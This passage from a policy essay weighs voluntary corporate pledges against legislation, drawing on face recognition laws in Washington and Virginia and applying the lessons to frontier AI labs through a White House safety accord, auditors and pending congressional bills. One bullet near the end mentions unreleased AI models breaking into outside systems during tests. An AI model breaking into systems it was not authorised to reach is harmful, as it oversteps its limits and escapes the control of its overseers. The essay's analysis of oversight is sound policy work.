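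More than six years after the pledges, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on face recognition. Because Microsoft is waiting for Congress to act, its refusal to sell still stands, but most buyers remain unrestricted.

### How companies shaped the state laws

Microsoft had more success in its home state of Washington, which passed a Microsoft-backed law on face recognition in 2020. Agencies must give notice, hold at least three community meetings and publish a civil liberties assessment before they use the technology. Vendors must allow independent tests for accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee.

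Microsoft could say that it helped restrict a technology that most states hadn't regulated. The sheriffs and police chiefs' association opposed the law, which suggests the law had some force. The testing rule also suited Microsoft, whose algorithms had done well in federal tests, but it would expose any vendor with a biased product.

The ACLU of Washington thought the law was worse than no law at all. It objected that the law required police to get a warrant only for ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking and live identification, that nobody had to approve the accountability reports, and that agencies would face no penalty for ignoring the rules. The governor had also vetoed a task force with seats for community representatives. The ACLU had supported two other bills that would have halted use of the technology while affected communities decided whether to allow it.

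Companies took part in negotiations on an earlier Washington bill in 2019. The ACLU said legislators held closed-door talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a business association, Biometric Update reported. The bill stalled, and one of the lawmakers involved later said the process needed "more voices in the room".

No one can know whether Washington would have passed a moratorium if Microsoft had not intervened. But the company gave lawmakers who wanted to act a milder option, and it promoted that option in other states. Bills in California, Maryland, South Dakota and Idaho used similar text, and a Microsoft lobbyist circulated a draft in Hawaii.

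Virginia more clearly weakened its rules, because a ban on police use of facial recognition was already in force. The legislature had passed the ban with little input from developers. A year later, company lobbyists "came prepared", in Reuters' words, to advance a replacement. The new law let police use software that scored at least 98% in one or more federal accuracy tests with little variation between demographic groups. It barred real-time surveillance and said that a match could not by itself justify a warrant. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign for the ban, said that companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

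The law that replaced the ban has real safeguards, including a federal test that a vendor with a poor product would fail. But a high score on that test doesn't guarantee good results on blurred stills from a shop camera, and the law permits the searches for suspects that the ban had stopped. The evidence from these two states suggests that company lobbying made some rules more likely but made a ban on the main use less likely.

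### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Frontier labs are at a similar stage, with voluntary promises in place and several bills pending. In 2023 seven AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration would also pursue bipartisan legislation. The administration, rather than Congress, issued a mandatory federal rule on safety reviews, which President Trump revoked on the day he took office in January 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported that Trump signed an order with a similar structure in June 2026, under which labs may choose to submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Such orders are hardly more durable than a company's pledge, because a president alone can revoke them.

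On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

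The accord's first deadline is 31 December, by which each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

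A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not examined anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), California has started to address it with two laws, signed in September, on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

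The accord also says little about customers. It covers how labs control their models, including how to stop the models from hacking other systems, but sets no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell other labs' models through their clouds, have not signed it.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

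In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation to make such measures compulsory, but opposed a general pause.

| Measure | What sets it apart | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
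| White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors and board reviews | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
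| Amodei's November proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing, power to block risky training, and perhaps 60 to 90 days' wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Proposals for legislation |

These measures would mostly support a lab's refusal to release a model until it is safe. If the MONITOR Act had been in force in April 2026, Anthropic would not have decided alone when a model like Mythos Preview could go on general sale, and a competitor would have needed approval to release an equivalent. As Transformer describes them, the bills do not protect a lab that refuses to let the government use its model for a particular purpose. A regulator that can block releases could even put more pressure on such a lab.

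Companies may also need a law to hold back together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's September commitment the same day. Four subscribers to AI services then filed a proposed class action, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may fail, and it isn't about refusing customers, but competitors who agree not to sell to someone run a similar risk. If Congress imposed the same limit on all of them, they wouldn't need to agree on one.

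### The case against relying on law

Legislation is often too slow for AI. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed, but OpenAI's models caught up with Mythos Preview in less than eight months. A law can prepare a regulator for future dangerous models, but restricting a current one still depends on the lab's decision.

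Law can also be weaker than the pledge it replaces. Virginia's 2022 statute permits police searches that Amazon's terms forbid. A company whose promise ends when a law passes would be free to sell for those searches, though the statute doesn't oblige Amazon to do so. The risk is greater when the government is the customer. A contract for "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit, and Congress has barely legislated on AI surveillance.

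Critics also worry that regulation protects large companies. In 2023, when OpenAI supported licences for highly capable models, O'Brien and Miller reported fears that the cost of complying would drive out smaller competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But a law that applies only to the most capable models would exempt most start-ups, and Amodei's plan would also delay Anthropic's own work. How serious the problem is depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

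In the face recognition cases, the strongest objection to relying on law is that the customer being restrained may write it. Microsoft argued in 2018 that it makes more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government. That argument is persuasive when the buyers are shops and landlords, but less so when the buyer is the government. Erie County restricted businesses' use of face recognition but exempted government agencies, and the Clearview settlement permanently closed the private market to Clearview while most police forces kept their access.

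One part of a government can restrain another, though. San Francisco's elected supervisors restrained its police, and the courts made British police forces write clearer rules. Legal limits on government customers are more credible when a legislature or court imposes them than when the agencies write their own.

### Conditions for relying on a pledge

A pledge may be enough if the developer supplies nearly all of a capability and a delay is useful in itself. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview met both conditions for a few months, giving defenders time to repair software. A pledge can work for longer if the main rivals hold back too. Axon and Motorola kept live face matching off most American police cameras for more than six years, but nothing stopped Axon from ending its pause.

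A voluntary pledge is also more likely to last if outsiders can check compliance and the developer has little to lose by keeping it. Google's promise not to offer a general-purpose face recognition API meets both conditions, though such a promise probably prevents little use of the technology.

Other pledges need law, and the appropriate tool depends on what is likely to go wrong:

- **Other sellers can serve the customer.** Police could turn to Clearview or NEC when Amazon stopped, so only a ban on use, with a clause like Austin's against borrowed results, would have reached most searches.
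- **The developer can decide what its promise meant.** IBM never defined "general purpose". A statute or court order needs a definition, and a judge would decide whether the Home Office contract fell within it.
- **The customer can punish the developer.** The Pentagon did so when Anthropic refused two uses of Claude. If Congress prohibited those uses, the military would have no lawful demand to make of any lab, and Anthropic would not have to defend the limit alone.
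- **Nobody outside can see a breach.** It took leaks to reveal what Unit 8200 stored on Microsoft's cloud. Duties to keep records and open them to an independent inspector would help, though secret military work would probably be exempt.
- **The pledge ends when a law passes.** Microsoft lobbied on the kind of law that would release it from its promise. It could have named an outside body to judge whether a law was good enough, or promised to keep refusing uses that a weak law allowed.
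- **The danger begins before any sale.** Some labs' unreleased models have broken into outside systems during tests. A promise about customers doesn't address that, whereas Amodei's proposed power to block risky training would.

A company has the least reason to resist a binding rule while it is already refusing to sell and has few sales to lose. Clearview accepted a permanent order after it had largely left the private market. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were in a similar position in June 2020, when a law confirming their promises would have cost them little revenue and held their competitors to the same limits.
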